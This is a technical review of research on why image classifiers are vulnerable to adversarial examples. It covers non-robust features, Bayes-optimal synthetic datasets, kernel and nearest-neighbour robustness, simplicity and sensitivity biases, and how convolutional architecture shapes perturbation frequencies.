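"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

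To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each photograph, they picked a new class, made an l2 change of at most 0.5 that led an ordinary network to assign that class, and labelled the altered photograph with it. A picture that still clearly shows a dog might be labelled "ship". They then trained a fresh network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine groups such as dogs and birds, allowing changes of up to 3.

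| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class always the next in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 10% or 11%. When the new classes were random, the visible content of a picture was almost unrelated to its label, so the network must have learned from the small changes. Using the next class in the list made the visible content misleading. A network that relied on it would call every dog a frog, since "frog" follows "dog" in CIFAR-10's list, and get almost every test photograph wrong. The network still got 43.7% right, so the changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

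Random errors in the boundary do not easily explain this result. If adversarial perturbations only exploited random errors from one training run, another network could not learn anything about real frogs from them. The result could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would pick up the same fragile features. In a further test with five architectures, those that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

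Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded how its second-to-last layer responded to each photograph. Starting from an unrelated photograph, they adjusted the pixels until the layer responded in nearly the same way, and gave the result the first photograph's label. Only features that the robust network used should then predict the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network. These are the results on unaltered CIFAR-10 test photographs and under l2 attacks:

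| Training | No attack | l2 change of 0.25 | l2 change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary, features of an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary, features of a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Ordinary training on the modified photographs produced a partly robust network. Ilyas and colleagues conclude from this that fragility is also a property of the dataset, and is not tied to a particular training method or type of model.

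### Which predictive features a learner uses

A classifier need not use every feature that predicts the labels. In the set where each image was relabelled with the next class in the list, both the visible content and the small changes predicted the training labels. A learner could have fitted this set just as well from the visible content alone, so the network's use of the small changes was a preference that the labels did not require.

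The same holds for the original photographs, where adversarial training raised robust accuracy at an l2 change of 0.5 from 0% to 70.9% and reduced ordinary accuracy by less than five points. Robust features therefore carry most of the information a CIFAR-10 classifier needs. Fragile features may account for the last few points of accuracy, but the gain in robustness is far larger than the loss in accuracy.

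Ilyas and colleagues describe robust training as a way to enforce a prior over features. They use "prior" loosely, but clarify the point with a mathematical example in which two classes have normally distributed inputs with opposite means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of x·(Σ⁻¹μ), which gives a coordinate a large weight if it varies little within a class, even if the class means are very close together on that coordinate.

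Suppose the first coordinate has mean ±1, depending on the class, and standard deviation 1, while the second has mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The best weights are 1 and 40. This classifier is 98.7% accurate, but the centre of each class is 0.125 from the boundary. Ilyas and colleagues proved that training against l2 attacks learns the same means but a covariance that is closer to equal in all directions. If the learner treats the two coordinates as equally variable, the weights become 1 and 0.1, the distance to the boundary rises to about 1, and accuracy falls to 84%.

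In this example, a classifier must give up some accuracy to be robust. Ilyas and colleagues point out that very similar tasks have a classifier that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet training with any standard loss still produces a fragile one. In those tasks the fragile features exist in the data, but the learner's preference alone explains why the classifier is fragile.

Later work has found adversarial examples that the theory of features does not cover. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment and got accuracies of 62.0% with random classes and 33.4% with the next class. They then used Nakkiran's method to make perturbations that fooled one network but barely changed the outputs of several others trained from different random starting weights. Networks trained on these relabelled pictures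 scored 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. These perturbations exploited flaws in a single trained network and contained nothing useful about the classes.

Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs. To see how common they are, they attacked a CIFAR-10 network with l-infinity changes of different sizes and measured how far each perturbation shifted the average output of four other networks. With changes of 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks shifted that average by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. With 8/255, the standard attack size, only 0.2% did, so bugs matter mainly for very small changes. Nearly all the perturbations of standard size affected the other networks too, which is consistent with shared features but equally consistent with a fragile preference that all the networks share because they had the same architecture and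 training method.

Crawford and colleagues also examined the network trained on a robust network's features. Its robust accuracy was 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 changed the outputs of other networks trained on the same modified photographs, so they were not bugs. When Crawford and colleagues extracted this network's features, the pictures resembled those made from an ordinary network. Their network had gone back to fragile features, even though the training set was designed to leave them out. They conclude that features depend on how a learner processes the input as well as on the dataset.

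### Image tasks with a known best classifier

Nobody knows the Bayes-optimal classifier for real photographs, so it is hard to tell whether a fragile network has failed to find a robust boundary or has correctly learned a fragile one. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by creating image datasets for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal classifier.

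One test uses artificial datasets for which the densities of the two classes, p₁ and p₂, are known exactly, so the best classifier picks the class with the higher density. Twelve of the datasets are based on CelebA photographs of faces, split by an attribute such as smiling or not smiling, and three are based on pairs of MNIST digits. A mixture of many normal distributions was fitted to each class, and new images drawn from these mixtures form the training and test sets. Each normal distribution varies in a few directions and has only a little noise in all the others. The new images are slightly blurred but realistic and varied.

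This classifier's robustness depends on the symmetry of the noise. If every component has the same small amount of noise outside its flat surface and the same spread along it, the classifier in effect picks the nearest surface. An image lies almost on its own surface and at least a distance D from every surface of the other class. A change of length δ alters each of these distances by at most δ, so the label cannot change until δ reaches D/2, regardless of the number of pixels.

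If one class is much thinner than the other in some direction, the most accurate classifier is fragile. Take a single coordinate with mean 0 in both classes and a standard deviation of 0.01 in one class and 1 in the other. The two densities are equal at about ±0.03, and the most accurate classifier assigns everything outside that range to the wider class. It is 98.7% accurate, but every correctly labelled input from the thin class is within 0.03 of the boundary. No prior can make it more robust without making it less accurate. A generative classifier would be just as fragile here, even with a perfect model of both classes.

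Richardson and Weiss made symmetric and asymmetric datasets. In the symmetric version, all the components had noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The asymmetric version added one component with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each class. An attacker needed an average l2 change of 3.3 to fool the best classifier for male and female faces in the symmetric version, but only 0.9 in the asymmetric one. On these images, changes below about 1.5 are nearly invisible, and changes of about 3 visibly alter the face.

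They then trained ordinary classifiers on the symmetric datasets, where a robust and almost perfectly accurate classifier is known to exist. They used a convolutional neural network (CNN), a linear support vector machine (SVM), and an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares an input with training examples by their distance. The average l2 changes needed to fool each classifier were:

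| Task | Best classifier | CNN | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The CNN was less robust than the best classifier on all 15 datasets, although its accuracy was between 98% and 100%. Neither the task nor a necessary trade-off between accuracy and robustness can explain the gap. A shortage of data is also an unlikely cause, because Richardson and Weiss increased the training set to a million images without significantly improving robustness. Wider and deeper networks did not help either. With a leading method of adversarial training, the only setting that made the CNN robust left it much less accurate than the RBF SVM.

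The linear SVM was even more fragile than the CNN, although it is trained to maximize the margin. The best boundary in these tasks is curved, and even the most robust flat boundary is close to many images, so a preference for large margins helps only if the learner can represent a large-margin boundary.

The RBF SVM's result needs some qualification because it was less accurate than the CNN on most of the face datasets. It scored 96% for smiling and 86% for brown hair, compared with 100% and 99% for the CNN. The attack also failed on some images despite having no limit on the size of the change. An RBF score can become very flat away from the training points, so a better attack might find smaller changes. On the digits, however, the RBF SVM was 100% accurate and still more robust than the CNN.

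### Kernel bandwidth as a prior

The RBF SVM's robustness depended on a single setting. Its score for an input x is

b + Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ·exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2h²))

where the xᵢ are training points, each αᵢ is zero or positive, and b is a constant. The bandwidth h sets how far the influence of a training point reaches. In a Gaussian process with the same kernel, it is part of the prior, and sets the distance over which the function's values stay strongly correlated.

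When h is much larger than the distances between images, exp(−u) is close to 1 − u. Training an SVM also makes the sum of all the αᵢyᵢ equal to zero, which cancels the terms in ‖x‖². What remains is a constant plus

x·(Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ)/h²

which is a linear classifier. Richardson and Weiss saw this in practice: with too large a bandwidth, the RBF SVM behaved like the fragile linear one. They used the smallest bandwidth that still gave high accuracy. The data and the type of classifier were the same in both cases, so the assumption about how quickly labels vary with distance made the difference.

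This assumption suits the symmetric datasets unusually well, because the best classifier for them also compares Euclidean distances and the attacks use the l2 norm. Richardson and Weiss therefore also trained the classifiers on real images. On five CelebA attributes and ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the CNN and the linear SVM were again fragile and the RBF SVM was much more robust. But on the CIFAR-10 pairs the RBF SVM was on average 7% less accurate than the CNN, and the best classifier for these images is unknown, so some of the difference in robustness may come from a trade-off with accuracy. The synthetic faces resemble the real ones, since CNNs trained on them lost only about five points of accuracy on real photographs.

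### Labels where there is no data

In the symmetric datasets, the adversarial examples lay off the thin surfaces that contain nearly all the images. Accuracy depends only on the labels within the support of the data, which is the region where inputs can occur. Outside it, classifiers can differ without losing accuracy, as the upright and tilted lines do. If the noise technically reaches everywhere, every point has a best label, but mislabeling points where inputs practically never occur barely reduces accuracy. In such regions, the label comes from the learner's inductive bias.

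One natural way to label a point outside the support is to copy the label of the nearest point in the support. Fawzi and colleagues proved that this preserves at least half of the robustness that a classifier has on the support. Suppose a change of length r moves an image x in the support to a point outside it with a different label. That label comes from the nearest image in the support, x′, which is at most r from the altered point because x is only r away. So x and x′ have different labels and are at most 2r apart. If images in the support with different labels are always at least 2 apart, for example, an attacker needs a change of at least 1.

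In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) asked which learners approach this rule as the training set grows. They applied the rule to the Bayes-optimal classifier and proved that no classifier is more accurate than the result. An equally accurate classifier may be more robust around some inputs, but not around all of them.

They studied nonparametric classifiers, which label an input by a weighted vote of the training points instead of fitting a fixed number of parameters. In the nearest-neighbour method, the k closest points vote. To reach the best possible accuracy, k must grow without limit but more slowly than the number of training points n. To also approach the nearest-label rule off the support, k must grow faster than log n, because the vote has to be right throughout a region and not just at a typical input.

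Kernel classifiers take a weighted vote over all the training points, with weights that fall with distance. Suppose a point off the support is at distance 2 from the "plus" examples and 3 from the "minus" examples. With weights of exp(−distance/h), each "plus" example counts e^(1/h) times as much as each "minus" example. This ratio grows without limit as the bandwidth h shrinks, so the nearer class eventually wins. With weights of 1/distance², the ratio is always 2.25, so the "minus" class wins if it has three times as many examples. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri therefore require weights that fall faster than any power of the distance, and a bandwidth that shrinks slowly enough. Their proof covers these classifiers but not the RBF SVM, which also learns how much each training point counts.

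Histogram classifiers divide the input space into cells and give each cell the majority label of the training points in it. They can reach the best possible accuracy, but a cell outside the support of the data contains no training points, so its label does not depend on which class is nearest.

In a small simulation with overlapping circles and 20% incorrect labels, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri compared an exponential kernel with one that falls off as a power of the distance. Both became accurate as the training set grew. The exponential kernel also became robust over the regions the theory predicts, while the power-law kernel did worse as the regions got larger.

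Frei and colleagues' nearest-neighbour rule was robust on clustered data for the same reason. But the nearest-label rule is itself a prior, and it depends on how distance is measured. These guarantees also hold only as the amount of training data approaches infinity, and in thousands of dimensions the nearest training image may be far away. Distance between pixel values is a poor guide to what a photograph shows, which probably contributed to the RBF SVM's lower accuracy on CIFAR-10.

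## Experiments on the preference for simple functions

The best-known inductive bias of neural networks is simplicity bias, the tendency to learn functions that are simple by some measure. Random networks already have this bias but are still easy to fool. Some researchers think simplicity bias causes adversarial examples in trained networks, while others argue that it protects against them. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring simplicity in different ways.

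### Four measures of simplicity

One measure of a classifier's complexity is the number of linear pieces in its decision boundary. In one dimension, a classifier that labels everything above zero "plus" needs one threshold, while a classifier whose labels alternate over five intervals needs four. The number of pieces doesn't depend on how far the boundary lies from the data, so the upright and tilted lines are equally simple by this measure.

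A function's frequency content describes how quickly its output varies as its input changes. If a classifier's score always lies between −1 and 1 and contains no frequency above ω radians per unit of l2 distance, its slope is at most ω. An input with a score of 0.8 therefore has a robust radius of at least 0.8/ω. "Frequency" can also describe the images themselves, where fine texture has a high frequency and broad shapes have a low one. A linear classifier that responds only to fine texture is a simple function even though it depends on high image frequencies.

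A function's sensitivity at a string of bits is the number of single-bit flips that change its output. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes it as a discrete counterpart of smoothness.

Description length is the number of bits it takes to specify a function. The parity function is very simple by this measure, yet it has the highest possible sensitivity.

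### Networks that use only the simplest feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) presents the main experiments used to argue that simplicity bias causes fragility. They use datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly but require different numbers of linear pieces. In one dataset, each input has 50 features, the first of which is linear, with "plus" values between 0.1 and 1 and "minus" values between −1 and −0.1. In each of the other 49, the classes alternate over five intervals, or slabs, with gaps of 0.2 between them. A random rotation then mixes the features.

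Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by shuffling a feature's values among the test inputs, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 slab features at once made no difference, and neither did increasing their number to 249. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples when the linear feature was missing.

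This preference makes networks less robust. A classifier that added up the signed distance to the nearest class boundary over all 50 features would have an l2 robust radius of at least 0.1 × √50, or 0.71, at every input. A classifier that uses only the linear feature has a radius of 0.1 at the inputs closest to the boundary and 0.55 on average. Shah and colleagues also found a single perturbation that fooled the networks on many different inputs, and 99.6% of its size was in the linear feature. Networks of different designs had nearly the same weakness, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them.

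Shah and colleagues found the same preference in images. They joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car for one class, and a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck for the other. Four standard convolutional networks relied on the digit and ignored the photograph, although one reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) repeated the test with transformers, which split an image into patches and mix information between all of them. The transformers were as biased towards the simple feature as convolutional networks.

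The preference can also reduce ordinary accuracy. In another dataset, the linear feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the other features had seven slabs and allowed 100%. The networks still used the linear feature and stayed at about 95% on test data, even after a search over step sizes and other training settings.

Averaging the outputs of several networks helped only if they had learned different features. When all the features were equally simple, separately trained networks learned different ones, and averaging their outputs improved test accuracy. When one feature was simpler but noisy, every network learned it and made the same mistakes.

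Adversarial training made the networks more robust but did not make them use the complex features. In a dataset with ten five-slab and ten seven-slab features, a classifier that used all of them could withstand l2 attacks of up to about 0.62, while one that used only the five-slab features could withstand attacks of up to about 0.30. Adversarial training against attacks of up to 0.25 succeeded by combining several five-slab features, but at 0.30 or more it produced no useful classifier.

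Adversarial training on the joined images against l-infinity changes of 0.3 raised robust accuracy from about 0% to between 98% and 99%, even though the networks still ignored the photograph. A network can therefore withstand attacks of this size using the digit alone. The ordinary networks were fragile partly because of how they used the digit, not only because they ignored the photograph.

### Tasks where only a complex classifier is robust

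A preference for simple functions does more harm if no simple function is robust. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs tasks of this kind. In one, the label is +1 or −1, and each coordinate independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. With 40,000 coordinates, their sum has a mean of 800 times the label and a standard deviation of 200, so a linear classifier that takes the sign of the sum is more than 99.99% accurate.

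An l-infinity attack of 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000, so this classifier fails completely. Rounding each coordinate to −1 or +1 before adding undoes the attack, so the resulting classifier is as accurate with the attack as without it.

Nakkiran proved that linear classifiers, which cannot round, face a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A classifier that uses one coordinate is 51% accurate with or without the attack. One that adds up three coordinates is 51.5% accurate, but under attack it is right only if all three coordinates are right, which happens 13% of the time. This trade-off exists only because linear classifiers are too simple, whereas in the task that Tsipras and colleagues described, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust.

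Whether the rounding classifier counts as complex depends on the measure. It has many more linear pieces than the plain sum, but its output is constant in a region around every possible input, so it is much less sensitive to small changes.

Nakkiran's other construction makes the robust classifier complex in a stronger sense. The input contains a string of bits z and one extra coordinate equal to ε·g(z), where g is a function that takes exponential time to compute, and the label is g(z). A classifier that reads the extra coordinate has perfect accuracy, but an attack of size ε can erase that coordinate. The bits survive the attack, so a robust classifier exists, but it has to compute g from them. Nakkiran concedes that such an extreme function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests that a more realistic g would be hard only for networks of a particular size.

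Evidence is mixed on whether image tasks are like this. Mądry and colleagues found that robust training needs larger networks, which fits Nakkiran's hypothesis. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) trained three ReLU networks on a small artificial problem and found that their decision boundaries were much simpler than robustness required. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest training point was much more robust than the networks.

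*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) gives evidence for the opposite conclusion. It compares classifiers trained with different numbers of output classes, all tested on the same two-class task. More classes slightly improved ordinary accuracy but worsened performance in robust training. However, "simple" here means having fewer outputs, not a boundary with fewer pieces. The result also concerns robust training, so it does not contradict Li and colleagues' finding that more detailed labels helped networks with ordinary training.

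Rounding itself has limited use for images. Most pixels in a scanned digit are nearly black or white, so rounding them loses little, but the colours in a photograph have no such natural values to round to.

### Adjusting the bias of CLIP models

The experiments so far used small networks or artificial data. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the simplicity bias of CLIP, a large OpenAI model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned its image networks on CIFAR-10. In two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, they replaced ReLU with a function whose smoothness depends on a parameter β. Setting β to 1 gives ReLU, and smaller values give smoother functions and a stronger simplicity bias. In a vision transformer, they multiplied the weights of the normalisation layers by a parameter γ, and smaller values again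 strengthen the bias.

Their measure uses image frequencies. They blended the low-frequency part of one image into another and recorded how much the model's scores changed, then did the same with the high-frequency part. The ratio of the two sensitivities is their measure of simplicity bias. These are some of the results, with PGD attacks of l-infinity size 0.03 and with nine kinds of corruption such as blur, fog and noise:

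| Model | Low/high ratio | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, β = 1 | 1.59 | 96.0% | 41.2% | 79.7% |
| ResNet-50, β = 0.8 | 2.24 | 96.4% | 28.1% | 81.3% |
| ResNet-50, β = 0.7 | 2.39 | 96.7% | 26.6% | 78.6% |
| ResNet-101, β = 1 | 0.57 | 96.9% | 33.9% | 84.2% |
| ResNet-101, β = 0.8 | 0.58 | 97.4% | 22.4% | 85.7% |
| ResNet-101, β = 0.7 | 0.85 | 97.0% | 22.7% | 83.7% |
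| Transformer, γ = 1.5 | 2.64 | 97.7% | 32.5% | 90.3% |
| Transformer, γ = 1 | 3.18 | 98.1% | 21.7% | 91.4% |
| Transformer, γ = 0.9 | 3.31 | 98.0% | 17.3% | 90.5% |

A stronger simplicity bias slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images in most cases but clearly reduced it under PGD. Accuracy on corrupted images was highest at an intermediate setting. The pattern holds within each model but not between models, since ResNet-50 has a higher ratio than ResNet-101 at β = 1 and is also more accurate under attack. There was no consistent trend under Pixle, an attack that rearranges pixels without using gradients.

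Chang and colleagues also made adversarial examples with one ResNet and tested them on the other. Lowering β from 1 to 0.7 in the model used to make the examples reduced ResNet-101's accuracy under PGD from 55.3% to 53.5%, and ResNet-50's from 53.9% to 52.8%. A stronger simplicity bias thus made a model slightly more useful to an attacker. Chang and colleagues list robustness to transfer attacks among the benefits of a stronger bias, but the experiment did not test this because the model under attack always kept its original setting.

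The PGD results also need caution. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually have almost no robust accuracy at this attack size, so a score of 41% suggests the attack was weak. The same model kept 88% accuracy under a closely related gradient attack. A smoother activation function may give an attack more useful gradients. Increasing γ may enlarge the class scores and make the gradients less useful, as multiplying the scores by a constant does. Some of the difference in robust accuracy may therefore come from how well the attacks worked rather than from the robust radius.

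A preference for low image frequencies is also compatible with robustness. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found that, after adversarial fine-tuning, the first-layer filters of CLIP models had shifted towards low frequencies, which reduces the effect of fine-grained perturbations on later layers.

### Activation functions fitted to the task

If the usual simplicity bias were wrong for images, a search might find a better one. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran such a search in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by learning new activation functions. Each function consists of straight segments joining about 50 points. An inner loop trains a network from new random weights each time with the function fixed, and an outer loop adjusts the function to improve accuracy on held-out data. They measured complexity by total variation, which adds up how much the network's output rises and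 falls along a straight line between two training inputs.

On four standard image classification datasets, learned activation functions were hardly more accurate than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a widely used smooth variant. When the networks had to output the class number as a quantity, the learned activations clearly improved accuracy on the same images, and the networks computed more complex functions. Learned activations also closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees on 16 tabular datasets, and made networks learn modular addition about ten times faster.

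Teney and colleagues conclude that the bias of ReLU networks is nearly optimal for image classification. However, their search optimised accuracy, and a function that is best for accuracy may not be best for robustness. For example, the polynomial ReLU barely changed accuracy on unaltered digits but greatly increased measured robustness.

They also tested images that combined a digit with a photograph, using ten classes. The ReLU network relied on the digit and did no better than chance, 10%, when only the photograph predicted the label. An activation function learned for the photographs made the network rely on them more, but with long enough training the network still came to rely mainly on the simpler features. Shah and colleagues had seen no shift on their slab data when they replaced ReLU with three other standard activation functions, so changing the activation function may have an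 effect only if the new one suits the task.

### Simplicity bias as data compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network will give up a simple feature for a more complex one. They treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. For a classifier p and N training examples, the cost to minimise is

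L(p) + N·D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the classifier, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that result from its predictions being worse than the true probabilities. The description of the classifier is a fixed cost, so more data makes accuracy more important relative to simplicity.

Suppose a learner can choose between three classifiers:

| Classifier | L, in bits | D, in bits per example |
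|---|---|---|
| Background colour | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| Object shape | 4,000 | 0.1 |
| Shape plus details of each camera | 20,000 | 0 |

The preference for simple functions favours a classifier that uses background colour up to 15,000 examples, one that uses shape from 15,000 to 160,000, and one that includes the camera details above 160,000. If shape is the only feature that stays reliable in new places, more data first improves performance there, then worsens it once the classifier includes the camera details.

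Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits. The networks had to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than five, and could use its shape, its colour or a small watermark at the edge of the image. Colour was simple but unreliable, and using the watermarks meant memorising many patterns. They estimated L from the extra error a network makes while it is still learning a feature, so a simple feature is one that a network learns from few examples. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to shape in one set of experiments and from shape to watermarks in another. The predicted and observed training-set sizes at which the networks switched had a correlation of 0.976.

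In this work, a "robust" classifier is one that still works when colours or watermarks no longer go with the same labels, not one that resists attacks. To apply the theory to adversarial examples, we need to know whether fragile features are simple or complex. If they are simple but imperfect, more data should help. If they are complex and add accuracy, more data should do harm. If a fragile feature is simple and perfectly predictive, its D is zero and the learner will keep using it however much data it gets. This may be why Richardson and Weiss's convolutional networks, which were already almost perfectly accurate, did not become significantly more robust with a million training images.

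The theory may also account for Shah and colleagues' result with a noisy linear feature. The feature gives no information about the labels of a tenth of the inputs, so encoding the labels with it takes about 0.1 bits per example, or 4,000 bits over their 40,000 training examples. If learning a seven-slab feature takes more bits than that, the theory favors the noisy feature. It would then predict that the classifier switches to the slabs with enough data, which their experiment did not test.

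### Low sensitivity as a kind of robustness

A function with low sensitivity is, by definition, one that few small changes affect, so a preference for such functions sounds like a preference for robustness. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, make this case. Suppose that each bit of a string keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise takes a random one. They proved that the probability of a change in the output is at most

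½·(1 − ρ^(S²))

where S is the function's largest sensitivity at any string. With ρ = 0.9 and S = 2, this is 17%.

For images, they added random noise to one patch at a time and counted how often the predicted class changed. By this measure, transformers were less sensitive than convolutional and fully connected networks. They were also more accurate than convolutional networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Training transformers for low sensitivity further improved their accuracy on these images, which suggests that lower sensitivity is one cause of their higher accuracy.

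Other work explains where the preference comes from. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) shows that a transformer can fit a highly sensitive function only at a very steep minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights spoil the fit. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, randomly initialised transformers have some input strings for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. It also finds that the bias towards low sensitivity persists after training.

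All this evidence concerns random changes or single flips, and low average sensitivity does not imply resistance to an attacker. For example, given 1,001 bits, the first-bit function outputs the first bit, and the majority function outputs the more common value. Only one flip ever changes the first-bit function's output, so its average sensitivity is 1. The majority function's average sensitivity is about 25, because when the two values are as evenly split as possible, flipping any of the 501 bits in the majority changes the output. Yet an attacker always needs just one flip to change the first-bit function's output and about 13 on average to change the majority function's, so by this measure the simpler function is easier to fool.

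This matters because a function with low average sensitivity must nearly agree with one that depends on a limited number of inputs. In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) found that influence was even more concentrated in three language models, where only 5 to 10 of 256 tokens (words or word pieces) had a large influence on the output. They propose measuring simplicity by noise stability, which compares a function's outputs before and after random noise is added to all the inputs. This measure captures the combined effect of many small changes, but only when the changes are random.

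A preference for low sensitivity can also lead a network to learn the wrong function. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) trained transformers on strings with randomly flipped bits, labelled according to the original strings, and tested whether they learned the true function. The transformers succeeded on some parity and majority functions where LSTMs, an older kind of network, failed, but they typically failed on random functions of a few bits. The best predictor for noisy strings is often less sensitive than the true function, so *Trapped by simplicity* argues that a bias towards low sensitivity leads transformers to learn that predictor instead.

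## Experiments that change the architecture or the optimiser

Researchers can test whether inductive bias causes fragility by keeping the training data fixed, changing the network's architecture or optimiser, and attacking the trained network. Some of these experiments have produced more robust networks. In others, the change only moved the weakness to different image frequencies or a different attack norm, or made adversarial examples harder to find.

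### Local convolutions and high frequencies

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position. Adversarial changes that fool convolutional networks usually contain a lot of high-frequency detail. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) tested whether the kernels' small size is responsible.

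One experiment compared ordinary local convolutions with three alternatives. Full-width convolutions share weights across positions but have kernels as large as the image. Locally connected layers have small patches but use separate weights at each position. Fully connected layers neither share weights nor limit each unit to a small patch.

The argument starts from the theorem that gradient descent on linear convolutional networks favours weights that use few frequencies. That theorem applies to full-width kernels and does not determine which frequencies the network will use. Small kernels are also constrained by the uncertainty principle, under which a pattern confined to a small part of an image cannot also be confined to a narrow range of frequencies. On a row of 32 pixels, for example, a kernel n pixels wide can have at most n/32 of its energy (its sum of squares) at the lowest frequency,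 or about 9% for a three-pixel kernel.

This stops a small kernel from having a very narrow range of frequencies, but those frequencies can still be low. A kernel with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ blurs the row and has only about 8% of its energy in the upper half of the frequencies. Applying it twice reduces that to about 1.5%. The 2020 proof for several layers assumes that a network's share of low-frequency energy is at most the product of its layers' shares. These blurring kernels are a counterexample, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

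In networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 with kernels 3 to 32 pixels wide, smaller kernels led to a larger share of high-frequency energy in the learned weights. The effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one. A revised version of the paper, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), compared local with full-width kernels on five datasets. Local kernels led to higher-frequency weights and adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of photographed house numbers. The pattern did not hold on MNIST or a similar set of clothing images, which contain little useful high-frequency information, so the bias depends on the data as well as the architecture.

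Another experiment gave every network the same extra feature to learn. Ortega Caro and colleagues added a faint signal to each CIFAR-10 photograph, in training and test sets alike, that identified its class. The signal was at low, medium or high frequencies. These are the test accuracies of linear networks in the deeper version of each design:

| Network | Low-frequency signal | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
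| Local convolution | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Locally connected | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Full-width convolution | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |

Without any signal, linear networks of these kinds scored between 35% and 41%. A fully connected linear network can represent every linear classifier, including those that the local convolutional networks learned, so it missed the high-frequency signal because of its inductive bias rather than a lack of capacity. The locally connected networks also made little use of the signal, so small patches lead a network to use it mainly when combined with shared weights.

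Vision transformers, which have almost no convolutions, had lower-frequency adversarial perturbations than a convolutional ResNet18 of similar accuracy. A transformer's first layer still applies the same weights to every patch of the image. Giving each patch its own weights lowered the frequencies further. Among large ImageNet models, Caro and colleagues found that perturbations had the highest frequencies in convolutional networks, lower ones in convolution-transformer hybrids, and the lowest in transformers.

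None of these changes made the networks robust. PGD attacks of l-infinity size 8/255 succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on all 18 networks in the 2020 study, including the transformers. Ortega Caro and colleagues concluded that avoiding small convolutions reduces the high-frequency bias "but not the overall susceptibility to attacks". The abstract of the 2024 version leaves out this caveat. Some designs may still have been slightly more robust than others, because moderate differences in robust radius can't be seen when an attack defeats every network.

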